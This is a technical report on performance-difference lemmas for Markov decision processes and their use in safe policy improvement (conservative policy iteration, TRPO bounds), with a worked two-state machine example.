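# Performance-difference lemmas for finite-horizon and average-reward Markov decision processes, and their use in safe policy improvement

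## Markov decision processes, policies and the three ways of scoring them

A performance-difference lemma is an identity that expresses the difference in value between two policies, or rules for choosing actions, in terms of how good the second policy's choices are when judged by the first policy's value function. Reinforcement learning researchers usually trace it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002).

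The practical problem arises when a decision rule, such as a stock-ordering program or a robot controller, is already in use and someone proposes a change. The people responsible want to know whether the new rule is better before they use it, but they have records only of the old rule. The new rule would also change how often each situation comes up, so the old records contain too much of some situations and too little of others.

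### The model and a small example

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s' | s, a) of moving from state s to state s' after action a, and a reward r(s, a). *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) adds the planning horizon, the period over which decisions are made. At each step, the decision maker observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the system moves at random to its next state. In one of Puterman and Chan's examples, a retailer's software checks stock levels each midnight and decides how much to order.

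"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the present state and action. The state therefore has to include any information from the past that affects them. If deliveries take three days, for example, the state has to include the orders already on their way as well as tonight's stock level.

A workshop machine with two states, working and broken, serves as a small example. An operator can run a working machine gently, for a reward of 1 and a breakdown probability of 0.1, or hard, for a reward of 2 and a breakdown probability of 0.3. A broken machine earns 0, and at each step the repair succeeds with probability 0.5. The machine starts in the working state. The workshop has always run it gently, and someone now suggests running it hard.

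A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each state s. "Always gentle" is a policy, and so is "hard one time in five". Puterman and Chan also allow policies that depend on the whole history or change from one step to the next. When there are finitely many states and actions, some policy that uses only the current state, never changes and never randomises achieves the best possible score under the discounted and average criteria below. Randomised policies still matter here because they allow small changes, such as moving from never running hard to running hard one time in a hundred.

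When the policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the states form a Markov chain, a random process with one set of transition probabilities. A working machine stays working with probability 0.9 under the gentle policy and 0.7 under the hard one. From here on, π is the old policy and π' is the new one.

### Value, action value, advantage and occupancy

Take the discounted sum of rewards first. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks a reward that arrives t steps from now by γ^t. The value of a state under π is the expected discounted sum from that state onwards:

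V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting in s and following π.

The action value Q_π(s, a) is the same expectation when the decision maker takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The two are tied together by equations that Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, list as the Bellman consistency equations. V_π(s) is the average of Q_π(s, a) over the actions π would choose, and

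Q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) V_π(s').

For the gentle policy with γ = 0.9 this comes to two equations in two unknowns:

V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(working) + 0.1 V(broken)]

V(broken) = 0 + 0.9 × [0.5 V(working) + 0.5 V(broken)]

The solution is V(working) = 8.59 and V(broken) = 7.03, so a breakdown costs the workshop about 1.56 in future reward.

The advantage is the difference between the two kinds of value:

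A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s).

The advantage of action a is how much better it is to take a now and then return to π than to follow π from the start. Running the machine hard for one step and gently ever after is worth 2 + 0.9 × [0.7 × 8.59 + 0.3 × 7.03] = 9.31, so the advantage of "hard" is 9.31 − 8.59 = 0.72. The operator gains 1 immediately and loses 0.28 through the higher chance of a breakdown. The advantage averages to zero in every state when actions are chosen according to π.

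The score of a policy, J(π), is its value averaged over the possible starting states. For the machine, J(π) is V(working), since the machine always starts in the working state.

Occupancy is the share of time a policy spends in each state. In the discounted case, later steps count for less:

d_π(s) = (1−γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s).

The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to 1. The score then equals 1/(1−γ) times the average reward when states are drawn from d_π and actions from π. The gentle machine spends a discounted share of 0.859 of its time working, so its score is 0.859 × 1 × 10 = 8.59, as before.

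A naive forecast goes wrong because it ignores the change in occupancy. If the workshop takes its old log and doubles the reward in every step where the machine was working, it predicts a score of 17.19 for "always hard", but the true score is 13.41. Hard running lowers the share of working time from 0.859 to 0.671, which the workshop cannot learn from a log of gentle running alone.

### Three scores

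The discounted sum is one of three common ways to score a policy, and they suit different problems.

Puterman and Chan give two reasons for discounting. The first is that, with inflation, a payment next year is worth less than the same payment now. The second is that the process may end at a random time. If it stops after each step with probability 1−γ, whatever the decision maker does, then the expected undiscounted total up to the stop equals the expected discounted sum. Their example is an animal looking for food, which a predator may kill at any time. Discounting is also mathematically convenient, because rewards of size at most M give values of size at most M/(1−γ), however long the process runs.

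When the number of steps H is fixed, no discounting is needed and the score is the sum of rewards. Feinberg, in *Total Reward Criteria*, considers this sum natural for such problems, and also for problems where the number of steps varies but is finite along most trajectories. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, gives chess and escaping a maze as examples of the second kind.

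With a fixed horizon, values depend on the time remaining. In the last step, running the machine hard has an advantage of 1 over running it gently, because a breakdown no longer matters. One step earlier the advantage is 0.8, and one step before that it is 0.72. Agarwal and colleagues therefore index values by the step h, and they let the transition probabilities and rewards vary with h too. They add that practitioners rarely store a separate policy for every step, because doing so takes about H times the memory. Practitioners usually put the relevant information about time into the state instead.

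Some processes have no natural end. For these there is the long-run average reward per step:

ρ(π) = lim (1/N) E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{N−1} ] as N grows.

Puterman and Chan recommend the average-reward criterion for systems that keep running and need frequent decisions, such as a queue where a controller resets the service rate every second. The undiscounted total reward would grow without bound under almost any policy, and there is no good reason to value reward in the next second above reward an hour later. With finitely many states, the limit defining the average exists for every policy that does not change over time. If the MDP is also unichain, meaning that under every such policy the chain ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, the average does not depend on the starting state. The advantage must be redefined with the bias (the total extra reward, relative to the long-run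 average, from starting in a given state) in place of V.

For the machine the three scores come out as follows.

| Score | Always gentle | Always hard |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 8.59 | 13.41 |
| Sum over H = 10 steps | 8.61 | 13.44 |
| Long-run average per step | 0.833 | 1.25 |

The first two rows nearly agree because stopping with probability 0.1 after each step gives a run of ten steps on average. All three rows favour running hard, but this agreement need not hold for other machines. If repairs are much slower, with a success probability of 0.05, the scores disagree because the discounted score gives too little weight to the long spells of repair. At γ = 0.9, running hard still has the higher discounted score, 6.99 to 6.17, but its long-run average is only 0.286, against 0.333 for running gently.

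Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, object that most successful algorithms train on a discounted score, while the usual benchmarks, Atari games and the simulated robots of MuJoCo, measure performance without discounting. In theory, a discount factor close enough to 1 removes this mismatch. Blackwell showed that a policy optimal for such a factor is also optimal for the long-run average, and (1−γ)J(π) tends to ρ(π) as γ approaches 1. For the original gentle machine, that product is 0.859 at γ = 0.9 and 0.836 at γ = 0.99, against an average of 0.833. But problems with a large discount factor are generally harder to solve, and Zhang and Ross cite reports that leading algorithms tend to break down when γ gets too close to 1.

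All of these scores are expectations, so they are risk-neutral. A certain 100 dollars has the same score as an even chance of 0 or 200 dollars. A policy with a higher score can still collect less reward in its worst runs than a policy with a lower score does in its own.

### Two conventions to watch

From here on, V, Q and A are discounted sums with no extra factor. Kakade and Langford multiply all three by (1−γ), so that values lie between 0 and the largest possible reward. In their units, the gentle machine has value 0.859 and the advantage of running it hard is 0.072. A formula in which every term is a value or an advantage is the same under both conventions, because the factor cancels. A bound that also contains the largest reward changes, and copying it from their paper without converting it introduces an error of some power of 1/(1−γ), which is at least a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99.

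Definitions of occupancy differ by a factor of 1−γ. Zhang and Ross, like Kakade and Langford, include this factor, so their weights add up to 1. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* leave it out, so their weights add up to 1/(1−γ) and the 1/(1−γ) in front of the average disappears. This report always includes the factor.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The guarantees that come later depend on how different π' is from π. The basic measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of absolute differences between two probability distributions:

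D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_x |p(x) − q(x)|.

The total variation distance D_TV runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. If the old policy always chooses gentle running in the working state and the new one chooses hard running one time in five, the distance between them in that state is 0.2. The distance is useful because it limits how much averages can differ. If a function f never exceeds M in size, its averages under p and q differ by at most 2M × D_TV(p, q). The same distance applies to policies, compared state by state, and to occupancies.

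Algorithms more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(p, q) = Σ_x p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

This is also zero only when the two distributions are equal, but it is not symmetric and has no upper limit. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

D_TV(p, q) ≤ √( D_KL(p, q) / 2 ).

A bound in terms of total variation therefore gives one in terms of KL divergence. Zhang and Ross extend this to averages over states, showing that the average total variation distance is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. It is then enough to control the average KL divergence.

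Replacing total variation distance with KL divergence through Pinsker's inequality loosens the bound. If the old policy runs hard with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.2, the total variation distance is 0.1. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.044, from which Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.149 on the distance. If the old policy never runs hard, the divergence is infinite however rarely the new policy does, so the inequality gives no useful bound even when the total variation distance is small.

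### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers who build on these definitions use the word "safe" for at least three different things.

- An update is safe if the new policy scores no worse than the one it replaces, and a learning method is safe in this sense if that holds at every update.
- A policy is safe if its expected cost, counted separately from the reward, stays within a stated limit, as in a constrained MDP.
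- A policy computed from recorded data is safe if, with high probability, it scores no worse than the baseline, the policy already in use.

A policy change can be safe in one of these senses but not in another. Switching the machine from gentle to hard running is safe in the first sense, because it raises every score in the table. If the workshop can tolerate a broken machine in at most 20 percent of steps, the switch is unsafe in the second sense, because in the long run hard running leaves the machine broken in 37.5 percent of steps, compared with 16.7 percent for gentle running. The workshop's log contains no hard running, so we cannot show from it that the switch is safe in the third sense without outside knowledge of how often a hard-run machine breaks down.

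## The performance-difference identity

For two policies π and π' scored by discounted reward, the identity is

J(π') − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[ A_π(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_π' and a from π'(· | s).

The identity, Lemma 6.1 in Kakade and Langford, averages the old policy's advantages over the states and actions that the new policy generates. The factor 1/(1−γ) converts the discounted share of time spent in each state into a discounted number of steps.

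In the workshop machine example with γ = 0.9, the old policy is "always gentle" and the new one is "always hard". The operator has no choice to make when the machine is broken, so the advantage there is zero and only the working steps contribute to the difference. In those steps, running hard has an advantage of 0.719. Under the new policy, the machine spends a discounted share of 0.6707 of its time working, or 6.707 discounted steps. The product, 6.707 × 0.719 = 4.82, equals the difference between the two policies' scores, 13.41 and 8.59.

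### Switching one step at a time

Suppose the operator runs the machine hard for the first k steps and gently after that. With k = 0 this is the old policy, and as k grows it approaches the new one. Increasing k by one changes a single decision. The operator reaches that decision by running the machine hard and runs it gently afterwards. The advantage measures the effect of this change.

| Hard steps before returning to gentle | Chance the machine works at the last hard step | Gain from that step | Score |
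|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 8.59 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.719 | 9.31 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.453 | 9.77 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.373 | 10.14 |
| 4 | 0.628 | 0.329 | 10.47 |
| 10 | 0.625 | 0.174 | 11.85 |
| No return | – | – | 13.41 |

The gain at each step is 0.719 times the chance that the machine is working, times the discount for that step. The identity adds these gains.

The proof in Kakade and Langford turns this into algebra. Take any run of the new policy, and at every step add and subtract the old policy's value of the current state. After regrouping, the discounted reward of the run is

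Σ_t γ^t r_t = V_π(s₀) + Σ_t γ^t [ r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t) ].

This identity holds on every run, before any averaging. The sum telescopes because the value added at the end of each step cancels the value subtracted at the start of the next. Only the first value remains, since the leftover term after T steps, γ^T V_π(s_T), tends to zero as T grows.

Averaging over runs of π' turns the left side into J(π') and the term V_π(s₀) into J(π), since both policies start from the same distribution of states. Given the state and action at step t, the expected value of r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) is Q_π(s_t, a_t), so the bracket averages to A_π(s_t, a_t). The remaining term is the expected discounted sum of advantages along runs of π', which the definition of occupancy turns into the average in the identity.

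Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, arranges the same steps as a recursion. In the notation used here, it reads

V_π'(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E[ A_π(s₀, a₀) ] + γ E[ V_π'(s₁) − V_π(s₁) ].

The last term is the original difference one step later, multiplied by γ. Applying the equation to this term repeatedly gives the full sum.

### A second proof, from the flow of states

The other proof does without runs and works with the occupancy directly. Write μ(s) for the probability that the process starts in state s. The occupancy of any policy then satisfies a flow equation:

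d_π'(s') = (1−γ) μ(s') + γ Σ_{s,a} d_π'(s) π'(a | s) P(s' | s, a).

Time spent in a state comes from starting there or arriving there. For the hard-run machine, the share of working time is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.671 + 0.5 × 0.329), which again equals 0.671.

Multiply both sides by V_π(s') and add up over all states. The left side is the average of V_π over the states π' visits. On the right, the first term gives (1−γ)J(π), and the second gives γ times the average of V_π one step later. Rearranged, this is

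−J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E[ γV_π(s') − V_π(s) ],

with states and actions from the new policy. Its own score is J(π') = 1/(1−γ) × E[ r(s, a) ]. Adding the two equations puts r + γV_π(s') − V_π(s) inside the average, which is the advantage once more.

The flow equation holds even if the new policy looks at the whole history when it chooses an action, because the transitions are still Markov. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, rely on this to extend the identity to any π' whatever, provided that the old policy uses only the current state. (They also point to a 1960 formula of Ronald Howard's as an earlier source.)

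Moulin and colleagues study imitation learning, where a program is trained to match an expert from a record of the expert's choices. The extra generality matters here because a human expert may well be inconsistent from one day to the next. In the identity, π' is the expert's policy and π is the program's, so the states are the ones on record, which is unusually convenient. But the program has no access to the rewards, so Q_π is unknown. Moulin and colleagues therefore look for the policy that does best against the least favourable Q in a given class.

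### Any function in place of the old value

The flow proof used almost nothing about V_π. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, carry it out with an arbitrary function f of the state. Define

δ_f(s, a, s') = r(s, a) + γf(s') − f(s).

Then for every policy

J(π) = E[ f(s₀) ] + 1/(1−γ) × E_π[ δ_f ],

where E_π averages over the states in d_π, the actions of π and the next states that follow. Subtracting this equation for π from the same equation for π' removes the term in f(s₀):

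J(π') − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) × ( E_π'[ δ_f ] − E_π[ δ_f ] ).

A deliberately poor guess at the machine's values is f(working) = 5 and f(broken) = 0. With this guess, the average of δ_f is 0.841 under hard running and 0.359 under gentle running. Ten times the difference is 4.82, which is the right answer even though the guessed values are badly wrong.

This matters in practice because nobody knows V_π exactly in a large problem. A neural network usually supplies an estimate f, and δ_f is then the temporal-difference error, the amount by which one observed step disagrees with the estimate. The general identity is exact for any such estimate, as long as we keep both averages. When f = V_π, the second average is zero and the general identity reduces to the ordinary one. Treating the poor guess above as the true value, and so dropping the second average, gives a predicted gain of 8.41.

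At the other extreme, f = V_π' makes the first average zero. The gain is then

J(π') − J(π) = −1/(1−γ) × E[ A_π'(s, a) ], with states and actions from the old policy.

This is the ordinary identity with the two policies swapped. Under the hard policy's value function, running gently for one step has an advantage of −0.561. The machine works for 8.594 discounted steps under the gentle policy, and 8.594 × 0.561 is again 4.82. So the old log contains the states this version needs, but using them requires the new policy's value function. Achiam and colleagues note that this takes too much computation to be practical, because searching over many candidate policies would require a new value function for each.

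It also follows that adding γf(s') − f(s) to the reward lowers every policy's score by the same amount, the average of f over the starting states. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so designers can use such a term to give a learner earlier feedback.

### Policy improvement

Suppose that in every state the new policy's actions have an expected advantage of zero or more:

Σ_a π'(a | s) A_π(s, a) ≥ 0 for all s.

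The identity then averages nonnegative numbers, so the score cannot fall. The same argument works from any starting state, so V_π'(s) ≥ V_π(s) for every state s. This is Howard's policy improvement theorem. Its condition concerns one decision at a time, followed by the old policy, and can be checked without knowing which states the new policy will visit.

The greedy policy, which picks an action with the largest Q_π in each state, always meets the condition. The advantages in each state average to zero under π, so the largest cannot be negative. Policy iteration repeats the greedy step until the policy stops changing.

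By the identity, if no action in any state has a positive advantage under π, no policy can score higher than π, and policy improvement can stop. Wang and Nargund (2021) observe in *Statistical Foundation of Reinforcement Learning* that, conversely, an optimal policy leaves no action with a positive advantage. Under the hard policy at γ = 0.9, running gently has an advantage of −0.561 and a broken machine offers no choice of action, so the hard policy is optimal for the machine.

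Neither proof requires the two policies to be close. "Always gentle" and "always hard" choose different actions in the working state, and the identity still holds exactly for them. The policies need to be close only when we replace the new policy's state distribution with the old policy's.

A new policy based on advantages estimated from limited data is usually better in some states and worse in others. The sign of the performance difference then depends on how often the new policy visits each kind of state.

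### A version with an entropy bonus

Many learning methods add a bonus for randomness, so that the policy goes on trying different actions. The usual bonus is the entropy of the policy's choice, −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s), times a positive weight α. The score becomes

J_α(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r_t − α ln π(a_t | s_t) ) ].

Here the reward itself depends on the policy, so the ordinary identity does not apply as it stands. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, repair it by splitting the bonus in two. They write −ln π' as −ln π − ln(π'/π). The first part uses only the old policy, so it can join the reward as a fixed function of state and action, and the ordinary identity covers it. The second part averages to a KL divergence. The result is

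J_α(π') − J_α(π) = 1/(1−γ) × E_{s from d_π'}[ Σ_a π'(a | s) Ã_π(s, a) − α D_KL( π'(· | s), π(· | s) ) ],

where Ã_π is the old policy's advantage for the reward r − α ln π. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Drift*, reach the same formula by applying one step of the new policy to the old policy's entropy-adjusted value. The formula itself is older than both papers: *Understanding the Complexity Gains of Single-Task RL with a Curriculum* (2022) credits it to work by Mei and colleagues from 2020.

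With the extra term, improvement requires the expected advantage to exceed α times the divergence, not just to be positive. Suppose α = 1 and the workshop goes from running its machine hard 50 percent of the time to 80 percent. The expected advantage in the working state is 0.138, but the divergence is 0.193. The regularised score therefore falls from 16.52 to 16.14, although the ordinary discounted reward rises from 11.30 to 12.63.

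If the comparison is with the best policy π* for the regularised score, the advantages drop out altogether. That policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), which makes Ã_π* zero for every action. Only the divergence remains:

J_α(π*) − J_α(π) = α/(1−γ) × E_{s from d_π}[ D_KL( π(· | s), π*(· | s) ) ].

*Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) includes this formula, and *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) has the finite-horizon counterpart, with divergence from a reference policy in place of the entropy bonus. *Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) writes the general identity with integrals, for continuous states and actions. In the formula for π*, the states come from the policy in use, but computing the divergence requires knowing π*.

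### Measure mismatch

The ordinary identity requires the new policy's occupancy, which a log of the old policy does not contain. Anyone who could run the new policy to measure its occupancy could measure its score directly.

Kakade and Langford call the underlying difficulty a "measure mismatch". When a policy changes slightly towards another, its score changes in proportion to the average advantage over the states it currently visits. The gap between its score and the best policy's score depends instead on the average advantage over the states the best policy visits. The first average can be close to zero while the second is large, in which case an algorithm that uses only the first will treat the current policy as close to optimal when it is not.

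One example is a row of n states with a goal at the right-hand end. Two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random needs 3(2^n − n − 1) steps on average to reach the goal from the left end. For n = 50, this is on the order of 10^15 steps, while a policy that always goes right needs about 50. Any log of realistic length from the random policy contains no visit to the goal, so every sensible estimate of the possible improvement is zero.

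Their remedy is to start the learner's runs from a more even spread of states, a restart distribution ν, instead of the true starting distribution μ. Write d_{π,ν} for the occupancy of π when runs start from ν. Suppose a method such as their conservative policy iteration has stopped at a policy π that leaves little to gain on these states:

Σ_s d_{π,ν}(s) max_a A_π(s, a) ≤ ε.

Then the distance to an optimal policy π*, scored from the true start, obeys

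J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε/(1−γ) × max_s [ d_π*(s) / d_{π,ν}(s) ].

The largest ratio of d_π* to d_{π,ν}, often called a density ratio, measures the mismatch between the two occupancies. By the identity, the gap is 1/(1−γ) times the advantage of the best policy's actions, averaged over d_π*. Taking the largest advantage in each state instead cannot lower this average. Because the largest advantages are never negative, replacing d_π* with d_{π,ν} then shrinks the average by at most a factor of the largest ratio.

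A cruder form needs no knowledge of d_{π,ν}. The first step of each run already contributes (1−γ)ν(s) to the occupancy of s, so d_{π,ν}(s) ≥ (1−γ)ν(s), and

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε/(1−γ)² × max_s [ d_π*(s) / ν(s) ].

(The appeal to this inequality in the paper's own proof has the sign reversed, though the text states it correctly elsewhere.)

The true gap between the gentle policy and the best policy is 4.82. The table shows the two bounds when every run starts with a working machine and when half the runs start with a broken one.

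| Restart distribution | ε | Largest ratio d_π*/d_{π,ν} | First bound | Cruder bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always working | 0.618 | 2.34 | 14.5 | infinite |
| Half working, half broken | 0.562 | 1.51 | 8.45 | 75.3 |

The even start brings the first bound much closer to the true value. Both bounds remain loose, partly because the first uses the largest ratio over all states, even though that ratio occurs in the broken state, where the operator has no decision to improve.

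The remedy also requires the learner to be able to restart the process in chosen states, which is easy in a simulator. Kakade and Langford describe this requirement as much weaker than knowing all the transition probabilities but much stronger than having one continuous run of experience. An update that raises the score from ν may not raise the score from μ, and they say that in general no method can guarantee both at every update. They suggest choosing ν from prior knowledge of where a good policy tends to go. A workshop that has only its log of gentle running cannot choose ν or restart the process, and has to start from the states that gentle running produced.

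## Estimating the change from the old policy's data

The performance-difference identity averages over the states that the new policy visits, and the log does not contain them. The obvious shortcut is to take the new policy's actions but average over the old policy's states:

L_π(π') = 1/(1−γ) × E[ A_π(s, a) ], with s drawn from d_π and a from π'(· | s).

An analyst can estimate this quantity, called the surrogate, from recorded steps by weighting each step by the ratio π'(a | s)/π(a | s), so that actions the new policy takes more often than the old one count for more. The weights correct for the change in actions but not for the change in states. They also fail for any action the old policy never took, so the workshop would need at least some trial steps of hard running.

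For the switch from "always gentle" to "always hard" at γ = 0.9, the surrogate predicts a gain of 8.594 × 0.719 = 6.18, but the true gain is 4.82. The estimate is too high because it uses the gently run machine's working time, and the hard-run machine spends less time working.

The surrogate is much more accurate for small changes to the policy. If a policy has adjustable parameters, the surrogate and the true gain have the same slope at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the score. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) points out that the slope doesn't show how small the step must be. Determining that requires a bound on the surrogate's error.

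### The error of the surrogate

Write g(s) = Σ_a π'(a | s) A_π(s, a) for the new policy's expected advantage in state s, and m for the largest size of g(s) in any state. The true gain and the surrogate average the same function g over different state distributions, so they can differ by at most

|J(π') − J(π) − L_π(π')| ≤ 1/(1−γ) × m × Σ_s |d_π'(s) − d_π(s)|.

The sum is the L1 shift in occupancy, which is twice the total variation distance. In the machine example, the share of time the machine is working falls by 0.189 and the share of time it is broken rises by the same amount. The shift is therefore 0.377, and the bound on the error is 2.71, compared with an actual error of 1.36.

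The bound is twice the error here because it allows for an expected advantage of −m in the states where the new policy spends more time, but in the broken state the expected advantage is zero. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021) replaces m with half the span of g, where the span is the difference between its largest and smallest values. This works because both occupancies add up to 1, so adding a constant to g doesn't change the error. With half the span, 0.359, the bound for the machine is exactly 1.36.

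Neither version is usable yet, because both contain d_π'. The bounds below all replace the shift in occupancy with a measure of how much the policy has changed.

### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford start from a weakness of greedy updates. If the estimated values are off by up to e in some states, the greedy policy based on them can score worse than the old policy by as much as 2γe/(1−γ), which is 198e at γ = 0.99. Their conservative policy iteration therefore moves only part of the way towards a proposed policy π':

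π_new(a | s) = (1−α) π(a | s) + α π'(a | s).

At each step the decision maker in effect tosses a biased coin, follows π' with probability α and otherwise follows π. Write 𝔸 for the average of g over the old policy's states, so that the surrogate for a full switch is 𝔸/(1−γ). Their Theorem 4.1 is then

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1−γ) × [ 𝔸 − 2αγm / (1 − γ(1−α)) ].

Until the first coin toss that selects π', the run follows the old policy, so its states have exactly the old distribution. The probability that π' has chosen at least one action before step t is 1 − (1−α)^t. In that case the states could have any distribution, so the average of g could differ from its old value by up to 2m. But g contributes at step t only if the coin selects π' at that step, which happens with probability α. The error at step t is therefore at most 2αm(1 − (1−α)^t), and summing these bounds with discounting gives the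 penalty in the theorem.

So the gain is proportional to α, and for small α the penalty is proportional to α². If 𝔸 is positive, a small enough step is therefore always safe, even when π' chooses badly in a few states. For the machine, with "always hard" as π', the theorem shows that any share of hard running below 8.4 percent is safe.

The algorithm itself uses a cruder rule. With R the largest possible reward, it sets

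α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R), which guarantees a gain of 𝔸²/(8R).

These two formulas use Kakade and Langford's units, in which 𝔸 is 0.062 for the machine and R is 2. This makes α 0.00077, or less than one hard step in a thousand. It is this small because the rule uses R in place of m, and R is 28 times larger than m here.

The full algorithm repeats four steps, with a tolerance ε in the same units:

1. Ask a learning method for a policy π' whose 𝔸 is within ε of the highest possible.
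2. Estimate 𝔸 to within ε/3 by running the old policy from the restart distribution.
3. If the estimate is below 2ε/3, stop.
4. Otherwise subtract ε/3 from the estimate, compute α from the result, mix in π' and start again.

Whenever the algorithm reaches the last step, the true 𝔸 is at least ε/3, and the update gains at least ε²/(72R). The score lies between 0 and R, so the algorithm calls the learning method at most 72R²/ε² times. When it stops, every policy's advantage, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is below 2ε. These guarantees hold with a chosen probability, because the estimates can be inaccurate by chance. The limit on the number of calls does not depend on the number of states, but it can be very large. For example, it is 2.88 million when R = 2 and ε = 0.01.

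### From mixtures to arbitrary policies

Mixtures are awkward when the policy is a neural network, because after 100 updates the current policy is a weighted mixture of up to 101 networks, and the user has to store them all. Schulman and colleagues wanted a guarantee for any new policy, however it is learned.

Let α now be the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and A_max the largest size of any single advantage A_π(s, a). Their Theorem 1, the basis of trust region policy optimization (TRPO), is

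J(π') − J(π) ≥ L_π(π') − 4γA_max α² / (1−γ)².

Here no coin toss chooses between the policies, so the proof tracks disagreements between their actions instead. If two action distributions are within total variation distance α, we can draw one action from each so that the two agree with probability at least 1−α, by using the same random seed for both in a suitable way. Two runs that use such pairs stay identical until the first disagreement, which replaces the first toss that selects π'. The surrogate correctly counts the advantage of the first disagreement and is wrong only when another follows, so the penalty contains α². The constant is larger than before partly because g(s) can now be as large as 2αA_max.

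(Zhang and Ross restate this theorem without the square. Their version is also true, because α is at most 1, but with the same constant it would not certify any amount of hard running on the machine. With the square, the theorem certifies shares below 2.4 percent.)

Schulman and colleagues then use the inequality D_TV² ≤ D_KL to replace α² with the largest KL divergence over all states. Pinsker's inequality, which *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses at the same step, is stronger and would halve the penalty.

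A maximum over all states is a serious practical problem. Nobody can check it in a large problem, and one rarely visited state in which the policy changes completely makes α equal to 1. Achiam and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over the old policy's states. They first bound the shift in occupancy:

Σ_s |d_π'(s) − d_π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) × E_{s from d_π}[ D_TV(π', π)(s) ].

The flow equation from the second proof of the identity explains the form of this inequality. Over one step from the old policy's states, the change of actions displaces a total of at most 2 × E[ D_TV ] of probability, measured in L1. Later steps move that displaced probability around but cannot increase it, and discounting reduces it by a factor of γ each time. Adding up over all steps gives the factor γ/(1−γ). Substituting the inequality into the bound on the surrogate's error gives

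J(π') − J(π) ≥ L_π(π') − 2γm/(1−γ)² × E_{s from d_π}[ D_TV(π', π)(s) ].

We can estimate the average distance from the log. The penalty still shrinks with the square of the step, because m is proportional to the step for small changes. But m is still a maximum over states, which the log cannot supply, so the bound cannot be computed from the log alone. If we replace the reward with a cost, the same inequality limits how much an update can raise that cost.

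### Maximising the lower bound

Write M_π(π') for the right-hand side of any of these bounds, the surrogate minus its penalty. At π' = π both terms are zero. If the learner picks the π' with the highest M_π(π'), then

J(π') − J(π) ≥ M_π(π') ≥ M_π(π) = 0.

The first inequality is the bound, and the second holds because the old policy was one of the candidates. The score therefore cannot fall at any update, and this guarantee requires no data from the new policy. Schulman and colleagues place the method among minorisation–maximisation algorithms, which repeatedly maximise a lower bound that equals the true objective at the current point. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the same argument with total variation distance instead of KL divergence in the penalty.

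In the machine example, with exact advantages and the average-distance bound at γ = 0.9, the first update raises hard running from zero to 2.8 percent. The guaranteed gain is 0.086, and the actual gain is 0.170. Each later update adds another 2.8 percentage points, so the workshop reaches the optimal policy, "always hard", after 36 updates. Ordinary policy iteration with the same exact advantages reaches it in one update.

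The extra caution is useful when the advantages are inexact. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) introduced two algorithms based on this principle two years before TRPO. They address the problem that policy iteration with approximate values can oscillate between better and worse policies. Both choose the policy that maximises a lower bound on the improvement, and stop when they can't find a better one. One mixes the greedy policy into the current policy with the same weight in every state, while the other chooses a separate weight for each state.

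The 2021 version by Metelli and colleagues adds an algorithm with a separate weight for each state and action. It also tightens the 2013 bound, which already used the span of g, by averaging the distance between the policies over states instead of taking the largest:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L_π(π') − γ/(1−γ)² × (max g − min g) × E_{s from d_π}[ D_TV(π', π)(s) ].

The span is at most 2m, so this bound is at least as tight as that of Achiam and colleagues. For the machine, it halves the penalty and raises the share of hard running that the workshop can certify from 5.6 to 11.1 percent.

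### What TRPO and PPO leave out

Schulman and colleagues did not run the algorithm that their theorem justifies. With the theoretical penalty, they write, "the step sizes would be very small". TRPO instead maximises an estimate of the surrogate over a trust region, the set of policies close enough to the present one:

maximise L_π(π') subject to E_{s from d_π}[ D_KL(π, π')(s) ] ≤ δ.

The practical algorithm departs from the theorem in several ways, most of which the paper lists. The limit δ is fixed, at 0.01 in all the experiments, and does not depend on γ or the size of the advantages. The constraint applies to the average divergence, whereas the theorem requires the maximum. The theorem also assumes exact advantages, but the algorithm estimates them from sampled runs. It solves the maximisation only approximately, then shortens the step until the estimated surrogate improves and the constraint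 holds. Without this last check, the algorithm occasionally took steps that ruined the policy.

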